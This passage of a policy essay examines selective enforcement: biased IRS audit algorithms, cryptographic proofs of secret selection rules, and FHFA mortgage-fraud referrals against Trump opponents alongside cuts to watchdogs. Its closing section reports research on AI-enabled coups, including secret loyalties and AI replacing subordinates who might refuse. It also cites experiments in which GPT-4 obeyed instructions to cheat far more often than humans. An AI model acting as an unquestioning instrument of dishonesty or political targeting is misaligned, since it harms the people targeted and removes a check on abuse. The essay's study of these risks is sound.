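They then calculated audit rates in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 70 per cent probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so it understates the gap. This method gives audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a ratio of 2.9.

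The second method, which gives the ratio of 4.7, fits a straight line to the audit rate as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 100 per cent, and compares the two ends. It overstates the gap if people with names and addresses more typical of Black Americans are audited more for other reasons, such as low income. The North Carolina records suggested that the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true ratio probably lies between the two estimates.

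### Wrongly claimed credits or unpaid tax

Black taxpayers claim the credit more often than others, but that explains only part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black taxpayers and 1.04 per cent of others, by the first method. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so the size of underpayments does not fully explain the gap either.

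To look for the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS carried out for research on randomly chosen taxpayers. Because the selection was random, these audits also reveal errors that the usual software would have missed. The researchers simulated auditing 1.45 per cent of the credit claimants in this sample, the real audit rate, using different objectives to choose whom to audit.

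| How the audits are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00 per cent | 1.04 per cent |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84 per cent | 1.09 per cent |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31 per cent | 1.23 per cent |
| Largest predicted underpayment of all tax | 0.45 per cent | 1.71 per cent |
| Largest true underpayment of all tax | 0.74 per cent | 1.63 per cent |

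The rows for true amounts assume perfect foresight, which no tax agency has. A model that targets wrongly claimed credits reproduces nearly all of the gap, while one that targets total unpaid tax reverses it. The IRS keeps its algorithm secret, but public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who are not entitled to refundable credits. The choice of objective therefore very likely explains much of the gap.

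The objective matters because different groups tend to make different errors. The claimants who owe the most are typically business owners who hide enough income to appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately non-Black. Black claimants are more likely to claim a child who doesn't meet the legal tests. One probable reason is that the rules can prevent an unmarried partner from claiming a child he helps to support, and Black Americans are less likely to be married.

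The algorithm's objective affects who gets audited. Suppose a tax office can carry out ten audits. Ten families have each wrongly claimed a credit for a child, and ten traders have each hidden business income.

| | Each family | Each trader |
|---|---|---|
| Credits wrongly claimed | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Other tax underpaid | $0 | $10,000 |
| Total owed | $5,000 | $12,000 |

If the software looks for the largest wrongly claimed credits, all ten audits go to the families and find $50,000. If it looks for the most unpaid tax, all ten go to the traders and find $120,000. Both versions predict perfectly and have a hit rate of 100 per cent, so a more accurate model would not change who is audited.

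The office might have an honest reason to choose the families. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that switching to selecting audits by total unpaid tax would raise the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold, though the additional tax detected would far exceed the added cost.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) examines how audits are spread across income groups, which can depend on whether a model predicts the chance of an error or its size. A model that ranks returns by the chance of an error will put a return with a 90 per cent chance of a $500 error above one with a 30 per cent chance of a $20,000 error, although the second is worth far more on average.

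The records that the software uses may also have widened the racial gap. The gap among claimants was almost 2 percentage points, but it would still have been about 1.1 points if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues found that birth certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father. The software may treat a father who is missing from the certificate as unrelated to the child.

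### Skew without political intent

The racial gap is not evidence of selective accountability, because nothing suggests that the IRS chose these taxpayers for their relationship to the agency. The software had no data on their race. The gap was similar for returns from 2010 to 2018, under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, which makes a partisan plan unlikely. Elzayn and colleagues cannot rule out deliberate discrimination in audits of people with higher incomes, which human examiners may help choose, but the gap in that group is much smaller.

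Politicians influenced which offences the IRS pursued. The heavy auditing of people who claim the earned income tax credit goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans preserved the credit's funding and the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement. The racial gap in audits appears to be a side effect of such priorities.

An enforcer could also produce such a side effect on purpose. If the traders in the example mostly vote for the governing party and the families for the opposition, officials can steer audits toward opposition voters by having the algorithm look for wrongly claimed credits. If critics force them to target total unpaid tax instead, they can still spare the traders by exempting businesses above a certain size or leaving out card-payment records, much as China's discipline offices could shield officials. They could cite cost or privacy to defend each choice,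 without mentioning a party.

US law is better at stopping officials from naming an audit target than from changing how an algorithm chooses targets. A letter from Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) cites section 7217 of the tax code, which bars senior executive officials from asking the IRS to audit "any particular taxpayer". The penalty is up to five years in prison. A request to change an algorithm's objective names no particular taxpayer, so the ban might not cover it. A taxpayer who challenged the new objective in court would probably have to meet the standard in *Wayte*, which requires showing more than that officials knew whom a policy would affect.

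Researchers could look for a political skew in audits the way Elzayn and colleagues looked for a racial one, this time by matching tax returns to party registration. Their study excluded information on party and voting, so it doesn't address this question. Any such study would need the Treasury's cooperation, which a government with something to hide could refuse.

### What the IRS changed, and the disputes of 2026

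The IRS accepted that it had a problem, the tax lawyer Leahey notes in *IRS Racial Audit Disparities Need Accountability to Be Resolved*. In September 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce postal audits focused on refundable credits. The IRS also planned to study whether it could check business deductions by post, which would make it cheaper to audit people like the traders. The 2024 study's data end with 2018 returns, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed.

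The main controversy in 2026 is whether political officials are choosing targets by name. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Trump ordered the IRS commissioner to ensure that no tax-exempt group was "directly or indirectly financing political violence or domestic terrorism", according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Vow to Amp Up Audits Puts Tax-Exempt Entities in Crosshairs* (2025). He also told the commissioner to refer such groups to the Justice Department.

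Weeks later, The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Team Plans IRS Overhaul to Enable Pursuit of Left-Leaning Groups* reported a plan to put Trump's allies in charge of the agency's criminal investigators and give IRS lawyers less say over criminal investigations. The newspaper's unnamed sources said a senior IRS official had drawn up a list of possible targets that included major Democratic donors.

Some of the cooperation is official. The IRS's criminal division told CBS News that it was working with the FBI to investigate people and groups that may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence. By April 2026 the IRS had 15 employees at the Justice Department for this work, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Moves Workers to DOJ for Domestic Terrorism Task Force* (2026).

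In November, *The New York Times* reported on an internal memo showing that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the administration's crackdown on left-wing groups. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) quotes the newspaper saying that the pages it saw did not identify the subjects, so it is impossible to tell whether there is evidence of real offences or whether the IRS has spared comparable groups on the right.

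Walker (2026), in *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups*, writes that IRS officials reviewed the finances of people who protested outside an immigration jail in Newark, New Jersey, including their Venmo payments. The memo also indicated that facial recognition and a tattoo database had helped identify some of the demonstrators. The Dependent Database starts with tax returns and looks for errors, whereas these investigators seem to have started with people at a protest and searched their finances. Their approach is much closer to the practice Jackson warned against in 1940.

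The IRS may also be expanding its powers and the information it collects. Klippenstein reports in *The tax agency could now target protesters, broad new guidelines suggest* that the agency's manual now lists threats to the government's "ability to govern" among the criteria for criminal investigations. A proposal would also make nonprofit groups disclose their leaders' convictions for fraud or terrorism on their annual returns, according to CBS News' *IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions*. The disclosure requirement is easier to defend than the manual change because it would apply to every group that files the return.

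Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, denies any political influence and told senators that the agency had "never" acted on the president's statements about his opponents. Democrats have a partisan interest in this dispute, as Republicans did in 2013, when the IRS faced complaints about its treatment of conservative groups. But the IRS has done little to reassure Democrats. In a September letter, Rep. Doggett, a House Democrat, complained that the agency had answered none of the sixteen questions he and his colleagues sent in April (Office of Rep. Doggett, 2026).

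### Proving that a secret rule chose the targets

The IRS cannot simply publish its selection rules, because tax evaders would adjust their returns to avoid them. But if the rules stay secret, a taxpayer cannot tell whether software or an official chose him. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose a way to prove that a secret rule produced each decision.

First, the agency makes a cryptographic commitment to the rule, which works like a sealed envelope. Software turns the file containing the rule into a short code and produces a separate key. The agency publishes the code, for example in the government's official gazette, and keeps the file and the key secret. Nobody can work out the rule from the code. If the agency later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the code, and the agency cannot in practice find a different file that also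 matches.

The agency has to publish this code well before the tax returns arrive. Otherwise, a corrupt official could pick a person, guess what his return will contain and write a rule to catch him.

The next step is to lock in the random choices. Some randomness is useful because evaders can never be certain of escaping an audit. But a dishonest agency could run the software thousands of times and keep the result it liked best. To prevent this, the software generates all its random numbers from a single starting number, or seed, so that anyone with the seed can repeat the run exactly.

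No single party should control the seed. Suppose an agency must choose one of ten taxpayers, numbered 0 to 9. It commits to a secret number, say 7. A public draw, like those Brazil used for its audits, then produces a 5. The sum is 12, and its last digit selects taxpayer 2. The agency could not have steered the result because it fixed its number before the draw. A real system would use much longer numbers and could add contributions from several organisations that distrust each other.

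The agency then runs the software and publishes two more commitments for each taxpayer, one to the information that went into the decision and one to the result. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. With such a proof, two millionaires could establish which of them is richer without disclosing how much either has. Here the statement is:

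committed rule (committed tax return, committed seed) = committed result

Anyone can check the proof by computer without seeing the rule, the return or the result. Taxpayers can check that the agency applied the rule it committed to, and the same one for everybody. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the agency to reveal the sealed information in private. If the agency refused, it would be admitting that something was wrong, and the court could assume the worst.

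The proofs can also show that the rule has some properties. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were different. A tax agency could similarly prove that a taxpayer's party registration did not affect the decision to audit him.

### What the proof cannot show

The IRS could have proved that it followed its rule in every case and that its software ignored race, which was true, but neither proof would have revealed the racial gap. Kroll and colleagues accept that following a rule consistently does not make it a good one. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, adds that the causes of bias often lie outside the code, in wider social processes. The agency could likewise prove that it had faithfully applied a rule designed to spare the traders. Somebody independent would have to read the rule or compare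 its results with random audits to detect that design.

The proof also assumes that the inputs are correct and complete. If a birth certificate lacks the father's name, the software will process the incomplete record as it is. An agency might also leave an ally's return out of the run. Kroll and colleagues discuss a similar problem in the US visa lottery, where an operator could add fake entries, and say it is technically difficult to prove that the list of entrants is genuine. The agency could give every taxpayer a receipt and let him check that the published list of commitments includes his return, but this would only partly solve the problem, because an ally whose return was missing would have no reason to complain.

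The proof covers the software's result but not the audit that follows. If the software flags an ally and a rival, an examiner can still accept weak excuses from the ally and demand a receipt for everything from the rival. The agency could also commit to the outcome of each audit, which would make the records harder to alter later. Auditors could then compare how often flagged allies and rivals escaped without paying. They would have to read the files to check an examiner's judgement, because they could not rerun it like software.

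Finally, the method covers only targets that the software selects, not criminal investigations that begin with an official's list or a request from the FBI. The IRS could therefore prove that it had chosen every postal audit correctly while its criminal investigators worked through a list of the president's opponents. To close that gap, the law would have to require a recorded reason for every case that people open themselves, and give someone outside the agency the right to read those reasons.

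## Mortgage records and accusations against US officials, 2025–2026

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates much of the US mortgage market. Like most large US agencies, it has an inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal right to read the agency's files. In 2025 the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, accused four people of mortgage fraud, all of whom President Trump regarded as opponents. The acting inspector general forwarded a report about how officials had obtained some of the mortgage records, and later lost his job. In 2026 the agency cut his former office's budget by almost two-thirds.

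### One man at the regulator and both companies

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee home loans, and together they back most American mortgages. The FHFA has overseen both companies directly since the 2008 financial crisis (Taylor and Prentice, 2026, *Exclusive-Trump appointee Bill Pulte’s housing agency obstructed watchdog, report says*). Fannie Mae alone owns or guarantees about one in four mortgages on single-family homes. Its files therefore contain what millions of people told lenders about their income, their debts and where they planned to live.

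Pulte, whose family made its money in homebuilding, took over the FHFA in March 2025 and soon appointed himself chairman of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which no earlier director had done. He was then in charge of both the regulator and the companies it regulates, so a Fannie Mae employee who thought the chairman had no right to see a borrower's file had little reason to expect help from the regulator.

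### What is known about the AI tool

On 28 May 2025, Fannie Mae (2025) announced an AI "Crime Detection Unit" built with Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Palantir's software looks for unusual transactions and behaviour that might justify an investigation. Fannie Mae's chief executive, Priscilla Almodovar, said it would search "millions of datasets" for patterns that nobody could detect before. Pulte said no one was above the law and that the technology would help find criminals. Officials said the unit would start with loans on apartment buildings, though the written announcement doesn't specify a starting point.

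Pulte has spoken of Palantir in connection with his fraud inquiries, but no published evidence shows that its software selected his targets, and there are two reasons to doubt that it did. He referred the first of the four, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, to the Justice Department in April 2025, before the unit's launch. Fannie Mae employees also complained that senior officials had improperly told staff to open the mortgage documents of James and others, according to Wall Street Journal articles summarised in *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* (Kurtz, 2026), a commentary hostile to Pulte. If the complaints are accurate, somebody chose James first and then looked for her file. The software could still have helped with the later referrals or with assembling evidence once Pulte had a name.

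The accusations mostly concern people who allegedly misstated which home was their primary residence. A simple program, without advanced AI, could list every borrower whose loan records show two primary residences at the same time. If it searched the records of 10 million borrowers and one in 200 had such an overlap, it would return 50,000 names. Many of these people would be innocent, such as people who had just moved, parents who had cosigned a child's loan, and couples living apart.

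An agency that referred four of those 50,000 people, all of them disliked by the president, would have to explain why it chose those four. But if officials open only the files of people they already have in mind, there is no list of comparable borrowers. The FHFA does not appear to have published one.

### The four referrals

Lenders usually give better terms on a home the borrower will live in than on a holiday home or a rental property. Someone who lies about this to get better terms may be committing fraud, but prosecutors must show that the borrower knew the statement was false.

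The FHFA cannot bring criminal charges, so Pulte sent referrals, which ask the Justice Department to investigate.

| Person | Position when referred | Alleged false statement | Response | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letitia James | New York attorney general | How she would use a house in Virginia | Denies wrongdoing | Indictment dismissed; two grand juries refused a new one |
| Adam Schiff | Democratic senator from California | That a house in Maryland was his main home | Denies wrongdoing | No known charge |
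| Lisa Cook | Governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | That homes in Michigan and Georgia were both her main home | Calls the discrepancy unintentional | No known charge |
| Eric Swalwell | Democratic congressman from California | That a house in Washington was his main home | Says it is his wife's main home | No known charge |

Cook's case depends on what she intended. *Fed governor fights back against Trump's mortgage fraud bid* (Once, 2026) reports Pulte's allegation that she named two homes as her primary residence within two weeks in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, does not deny a discrepancy in the paperwork but calls it an "inadvertent oversight". Two conflicting forms signed so close together could indicate dishonesty or carelessness. Her correspondence with the lenders might show which, and what each lender already knew about her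 other home would also matter.

Swalwell disputes the accusation itself. Inman's *Rep. Eric Swalwell sues Pulte, FHFA, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2025) describes a sworn affidavit that lists the Washington house as his wife's primary residence and him as a California resident. If the lender had that affidavit when it made the loan, he probably didn't deceive anyone.

Nobody has proved an offence in any of the four cases, so some or all of them may be baseless accusations rather than selective accountability. The choice of whom to accuse could be biased whether or not the accusations are true.

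### Similar mortgages among Trump's allies

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2025 that Trump had signed mortgages on two neighbouring houses in Palm Beach, Florida, about seven weeks apart in 1993 and 1994. He pledged in each mortgage that the house would be his principal residence, but he was living in New York at the time and appears to have rented both houses out. The White House responded that both loans came from the same lender, which was unlikely to have agreed to defraud itself.

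That answer is somewhat persuasive, because a lender that knows about both pledges is not obviously a victim. Anyone else whose lender knew the facts should then be able to use the same defence. On the available evidence, Trump's pledges look further from the truth than Cook's, but his loans are more than 30 years old, far too old to prosecute. Like former president Cardoso in Brazil, he is therefore not a comparable offender for a criminal case.

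The age of a loan matters less to the attempt to remove Cook from office, because fitness for office does not depend on a time limit for prosecution. Trump treated the statements on her mortgage forms as proof that she was unfit to serve. His own loans are a reason to doubt that he considers such statements disqualifying.

ProPublica also found that three members of Trump's cabinet at the time, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, Sean Duffy and Lee Zeldin, had primary-residence mortgages on more than one home. The White House said all three had followed the law. They are a better comparison with Cook than Trump is, because their loans were recent and they too held senior federal posts. But the public records omit most of what a prosecutor would need to know, such as whether the borrowers moved in, what they told the lender and whether they got a lower rate.

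Pulte could find out much more easily than any journalist, at least for loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had backed. He is not known to have referred any of the three. That is good evidence that he applied a double standard in choosing whom to accuse, but weaker evidence that the three did anything wrong. The same caution applies to the people he did refer.

Lowell has used the comparison in Cook's defence, writing in an August 2026 letter to the White House that Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Attorney General Todd Blanche had each reportedly listed several properties as a primary residence. The claim about Blanche may have an innocent explanation. The Justice Department says he has one mortgage of his own and cosigned a loan for his son, according to Talking Points Memo's *LOL* (2026). A son's main home could easily appear under his father's name, much as the home of Swalwell's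 wife appeared under Swalwell's, and a crude search for matching names would flag both men.

### Pulte's defence

Pulte has defended the accusations as part of an effort to root out mortgage fraud, and there is evidence of a wider effort. By September 2026, the FHFA had barred 51 people that year from working with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, more than in any previous calendar year, according to Martinez (2026), in *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks*.

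This figure makes it hard to argue that Pulte cares only about Trump's critics. But it is weak evidence of how he chose the four, because barring someone from doing business with the two companies is a different decision from opening a senator's mortgage file. The shrewd enforcer in the example of 1,000 officials also investigated some people outside the rival camp.

Pulte could also argue that false statements by senior officials deserve special attention, because the public expects them to obey the law and their cases deter others. That is a respectable reason to start with senior officials, but it would apply equally to members of the cabinet.

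### The report that he examined Todd Blanche's mortgages

In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Pulte had also examined Blanche's mortgages. The two men had clashed over whether the mortgage cases were viable, according to Talking Points Memo. Blanche had been deputy attorney general when prosecutors charged James, and his department had to decide what to do with Pulte's referrals. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that some officials believed Pulte was collecting information on Blanche and others to undermine them and press them to pursue the investigations faster.

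Pulte has denied the report through his lawyer. The FHFA and the Justice Department both called it an attempt to divide the two men. The sources describe only what some officials believed about Pulte's motive and do not document a threat.

If the report is accurate, this part of the case most resembles Kuchma's Ukraine, where the president kept files on his own subordinates. An official who can search most of the country's mortgages can look for leverage over the prosecutors who handle his referrals, as well as over opponents. There is no sign that Pulte gained leverage over Blanche, who later became attorney general. If the Justice Department's account of the mortgages is right, Pulte does not seem to have found much.

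According to Kurtz, the Justice Department looked into whether Pulte and other officials improperly shared information about the Schiff investigation. The outcome of that inquiry is not public.

### How the internal watchdogs lost their jobs

Before the James indictment, Fannie Mae's internal safeguards had begun to work. Its ethics and investigations group received the complaints about access to mortgage documents and tried to find out who had given the orders, whether Pulte had the authority to request the files, and whether officials had followed the proper procedure. The group then took the matter to the FHFA's inspector general.

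The acting inspector general, Joe Allen, passed the report to the federal prosecutors in eastern Virginia who were handling the James case. One of the newspaper's sources said he did so partly because the information might help James defend herself. Prosecutors generally have to give defendants evidence that favours them, so sending them the report may have mattered more than anything else he could have done with it.

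Allen was no longer in the job by November 2025. Around the same time, the administration fired about a dozen officials from Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations unit. Kurtz considers this clear retaliation. The sequence suggests retaliation, but most of the account comes from unnamed people, and Pulte was also forcing out hundreds of other employees at the regulator and the two companies. Whatever the reason, the people who had asked how officials obtained the records could no longer investigate.

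No one has permanently replaced Allen. James Hodge, a deputy, has been running the office. In the summer of 2026, he and his staff were in a dispute with the FHFA over access to records. They believed they had reached an understanding with the agency in mid-August, but two weeks later the FHFA told them it was drastically cutting their funding.

The FHFA could do this because the law gives it control over its inspector general's funding. The money comes from fees the FHFA collects from the companies it regulates, not from a budget set by Congress. The inspector general's office had asked for $57.6 million for the financial year that began in October 2026, and the FHFA allowed it $20 million. Hodge wrote in a letter that the agency had transferred the funds on time in every earlier year. Democratic senators quoted the letter in their protest to Pulte, which the Senate Banking Committee published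 (2026).

Hodge expected to lose 70 to 80 per cent of his staff and to end essentially all of the office's criminal investigations. Since 2011 those investigations had led to more than 1,270 convictions for mortgage fraud and other crimes. An agency head whose priority was catching fraudsters would have good reason to keep the investigators, so the cut is stronger evidence against Pulte's defence of the referrals than any of the statistics are for it.

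The FHFA replies that the watchdog is too expensive. A spokesperson said the original request was nearly nine times the average budget of other federal watchdogs (Kingsley and Baynes, 2026, *FHFA watchdog accuses Pulte of 'unprecedented' obstruction*). That might justify a careful review and a gradual reduction, but it doesn't explain why the agency had to remove most of the money within weeks of a dispute over records. The average is also a doubtful comparison, since few agencies oversee companies with trillions of dollars in assets.

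On 30 October, Hodge's office sent Congress a report accusing the FHFA of "unprecedented" obstruction. The office said the agency had refused to provide records in at least three evaluations, including one about a lender whose apartment-building loans had defaulted in 2024. The FHFA called this incorrect and said its staff had completed 56 document requests and attended 16 hour-long meetings for three recent reviews. Taylor and Prentice checked the office's earlier reports and found no complaint of interference in at least a decade.

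None of the three evaluations was about the referrals, so the dispute is not direct evidence that Pulte cut the budget to hide how he chose his targets. Whatever his motive, an office with perhaps 20 or 30 people left could not easily investigate him. By the end of October its staff had received furlough notices, and its leaders were still asking lawmakers to stop the cuts.

### An auditor Pulte cannot dismiss

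The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress, so Pulte does not control its staff or budget. In November 2025, eight Democratic senators asked it to examine the referrals, including Pulte's alleged access to confidential mortgage data and whether he had used FHFA resources for political investigations (Inman, *GAO Will Look Into Claims Pulte has Weaponized Fannie and Freddie*, 2025). In a letter of 1 December accepting the request, the GAO said it would determine whether officials had "misused federal authority and resources" (quoted in Real Estate News, 2025).

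The GAO has said it may finish its review in late 2026 or early 2027. The review could answer questions that the criminal cases left unanswered, including who first asked for each file and whether anyone looked at comparable borrowers. The GAO can publish findings but cannot punish anyone, and it needs records that the FHFA holds.

Getting those records may be difficult. In January 2026 the FHFA announced its seventeenth consecutive clean audit from the GAO (*U.S. Federal Housing Receives Best Result from Annual GAO Audit*, 2026). On 4 December the GAO reported that it could not audit the agency's 2026 accounts at all, because the FHFA had not given it access to the information, staff or computer systems it needed (*Status Report*). The annual audit is separate from the review of the referrals, but an agency that withholds its accounts from a legally required audit may well withhold its search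 records too.

### Swalwell's lawsuit

Pulte referred Swalwell on 13 November 2025, and Swalwell sued twelve days later. He claimed that the government had violated a federal privacy law and retaliated against him for his criticism of Trump, which the First Amendment protects (Abufarha, 2025, *Swalwell v. Pulte*).

The privacy claim was unusual because it did not depend on whether the accused was guilty. A defendant who alleges selective prosecution has to identify someone in a similar position whom prosecutors did not charge. A claim about misuse of records concerns how an official got the file and what the official did with it, and the victim may be able to prove that without knowing about anyone else's mortgage.

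Swalwell's lawsuit ended without a ruling on its merits. He dropped Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from the case in February 2026, and on 23 March the judge dismissed the rest because both sides agreed to it, leaving Swalwell free to sue again. Mortgage Professional's *Swalwell drops mortgage suit, California residency challenge falters* reports that his campaign spokesman, Micah Beasley, presented the outcome as a victory, saying "We called his bluff" and that Pulte had "never brought it". Pulte did not comment.

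Beasley may be right that the lawsuit discouraged further action, although a weak referral might have failed anyway. Because the case ended, Pulte never had to explain under oath how he got the records. Whether it is legal to search borrowers' files for political opponents remains undecided.

### Trump v. Cook

Most people Trump might want to remove from a federal agency no longer have much legal protection. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president needed cause to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. It treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The law still lets a president remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", and the government had not challenged it. An accusation of fraud was therefore more useful against Cook than it would be against an official Trump could dismiss without cause.

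Trump announced in August 2025 that he was removing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook, citing alleged false statements on her mortgage applications. Cook sued, and a district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. The Supreme Court upheld that order by five votes to four. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), explains that Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that she was entitled to some explanation of the evidence, some way to answer it and a deadline for doing so.

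The majority did not decide whether a mistake or a lie on a mortgage form was sufficient cause. It said the threshold should be "substantial", given the central bank's long independence, and that judges could review whether a president had met it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whose vote the majority needed, added that the outcome would depend on the facts that emerged. Of the four dissenters, only Clarence Thomas would have held that the president needs no cause.

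The Court also noted that Trump could try again if he followed the right procedure, and he did. On 5 August his aide Dan Scavino wrote to Cook that there was "sufficient reason to believe" she had made false statements. Lowell sent a five-page rebuttal later that month. In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" and ordered Cook to attend a White House hearing in early November (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Both sides then asked the judge to pause her lawsuit during that process, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

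The committee's members are Trump's chief economic adviser, the official he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and his choice for labour secretary. Lowell called it "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision" and said on 17 November that Cook would not take part, as ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports. The White House had already warned that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" from her absence, meaning it could count her silence against her. The hearing is scheduled for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*.

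### How much a hearing protects

The right to notice and a hearing has kept Cook in office for more than a year after Trump tried to fire her, while people under investigation in India often wait in jail or with their property frozen. The right has also forced the White House to put its accusation in writing. If Trump fires her again, judges will be able to compare his stated reason with the evidence, which they could not do if a president could dismiss her without giving a reason.

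But a hearing before the president's own appointees lets the accuser choose the judges. Cook has good reasons to stay away, because anything she says could help a criminal case against her, and attending might suggest that she accepts the committee as fair. If she doesn't attend, Trump can argue that he gave her the opportunity the Supreme Court required. The courts will then have to decide whether a chance to respond is meaningful when the people hearing the response work for a president who has already made up his mind.

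Notice and a hearing also don't address how the target was chosen. The committee must decide whether there is cause to fire Cook, but nothing requires it to ask why Pulte opened her file or whether he looked at similar loans taken out by cabinet members. A stronger rule would require the agency's notice to state the date and origin of the search, who requested it and how many other borrowers the agency checked. The target could then challenge the selection as well as the evidence.

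### What Trump and Pulte gained

No one has so far been removed from office over the accusations. Cook is still a governor, none of the four has been convicted, and the only one known to have been charged no longer faces charges. Trump wanted much lower interest rates, but the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee left its target unchanged in January and March 2026, as Once notes. Judged by these results, the shift in power was small, and courts and grand juries deserve much of the credit.

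The effect could still grow. Cook holds one of seven seats on the Federal Reserve Board, and her term runs until 2038, almost a decade after Trump's presidency ends. If he removed her, he could fill her seat with his own choice, subject to Senate confirmation. Every other governor would also know that an old loan application can put a job at risk. That fear might influence their decisions without leaving evidence, and nobody appears to have measured it.

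The accusations have also harmed the people accused. Swalwell complained of legal bills, emotional distress and damage to his reputation, and Cook has spent more than a year defending her job. Pulte could cause this harm by sending a letter, even if the Justice Department never found enough evidence to charge anyone.

Control over the mortgage records has changed more than control over the offices the accused officials hold. When Pulte arrived, Fannie Mae had an ethics unit that could question a request for a borrower's file, and the FHFA had an inspector general with about 100 staff. Pulte has since become chairman of both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the ethics unit has lost about a dozen officials, and the inspector general's office is preparing to lose most of its staff. If these changes last, they meet the definition of power concentration. A later director could restore the office's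 budget and rehire investigators, but the law would let the next director cut the budget again.

The failed cases do not seem to have hurt Pulte's standing. In June 2026 he also became acting director of national intelligence (Volkova, 2026, *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda*), though he was on his way out of that post by the end of July. The same month, the FHFA asked Congress for the power to sue people for mortgage fraud itself (Nunes, 2026, *FHFA seeks power to sue for mortgage fraud*). Currently, Pulte has to persuade the Justice Department that a referral is worth pursuing, and prosecutors can let a weak one drop. With its own power to sue, the agency could search the files, choose the defendant and take the case to court without asking anyone else.

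## What changes when one party controls an AI investigator

Fannie Mae employees and an acting inspector general hindered Pulte in the mortgage cases. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, considers what leaders could do if AI replaced subordinates who might object.

Their scenario assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as political strategy, hacking and weapons design. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. The study is mostly about military force, but a short passage covers law enforcement. Governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. Cheap AI labour would ease that shortage, which the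 three researchers think could enable "selective enforcement of laws against political opponents". Replacing government employees with loyal AI would also remove people who might refuse an order or expose it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't explain how such enforcement would work. One extension of their argument is that an enforcer would search everybody's records, charge only its rivals and keep the remaining evidence as leverage. This needs far less capable AI than a coup does, because software that matches bank records with public tenders would be enough. But AI would have to make searches much less work and carry out orders that people might refuse, and one party would have to be able to keep the results to itself.

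### Cheap searches and costly proof

AI and simpler software already make some searches much cheaper, as DeepSeek's reported work on shell companies in China and the IRS's automated postal audits suggest. Brazil's lottery, by contrast, required a team of auditors to visit each town.

A flag is not proof, so somebody still has to interview witnesses, rule out innocent explanations and persuade a court. A bribe paid in cash may leave no record. This is the best objection, but it does little to protect the enforcer's rivals. Suppose the 1,000 officials in the earlier example face software that flags 80 per cent of the guilty and 5 per cent of the innocent, as in the low-threshold example from China.

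| | Rivals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty officials flagged | 32 | 288 |
| Innocent officials flagged | 3 | 27 |
| Guilty officials missed | 8 | 72 |

The enforcer can still carry out only 40 proper investigations. Without the software, it investigated 40 rivals chosen blindly and charged about 16. With the software, it can investigate all 35 flagged rivals and charge 32, with five investigations left over. It can also use the shortage of investigators as a respectable excuse for ignoring the 315 flags on everyone else.

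### AI staff who do not refuse

An AI investigator might be more obedient than the human subordinates governments have depended on, who have often proved unreliable. Ukrainian security officers leaked wiretaps of election fraud in 2004, and Comey's lawyers say a US attorney lost his job because he would not indict their client.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this. Participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report die rolls on their behalf, and higher numbers earned more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent for the language model GPT-4. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent.

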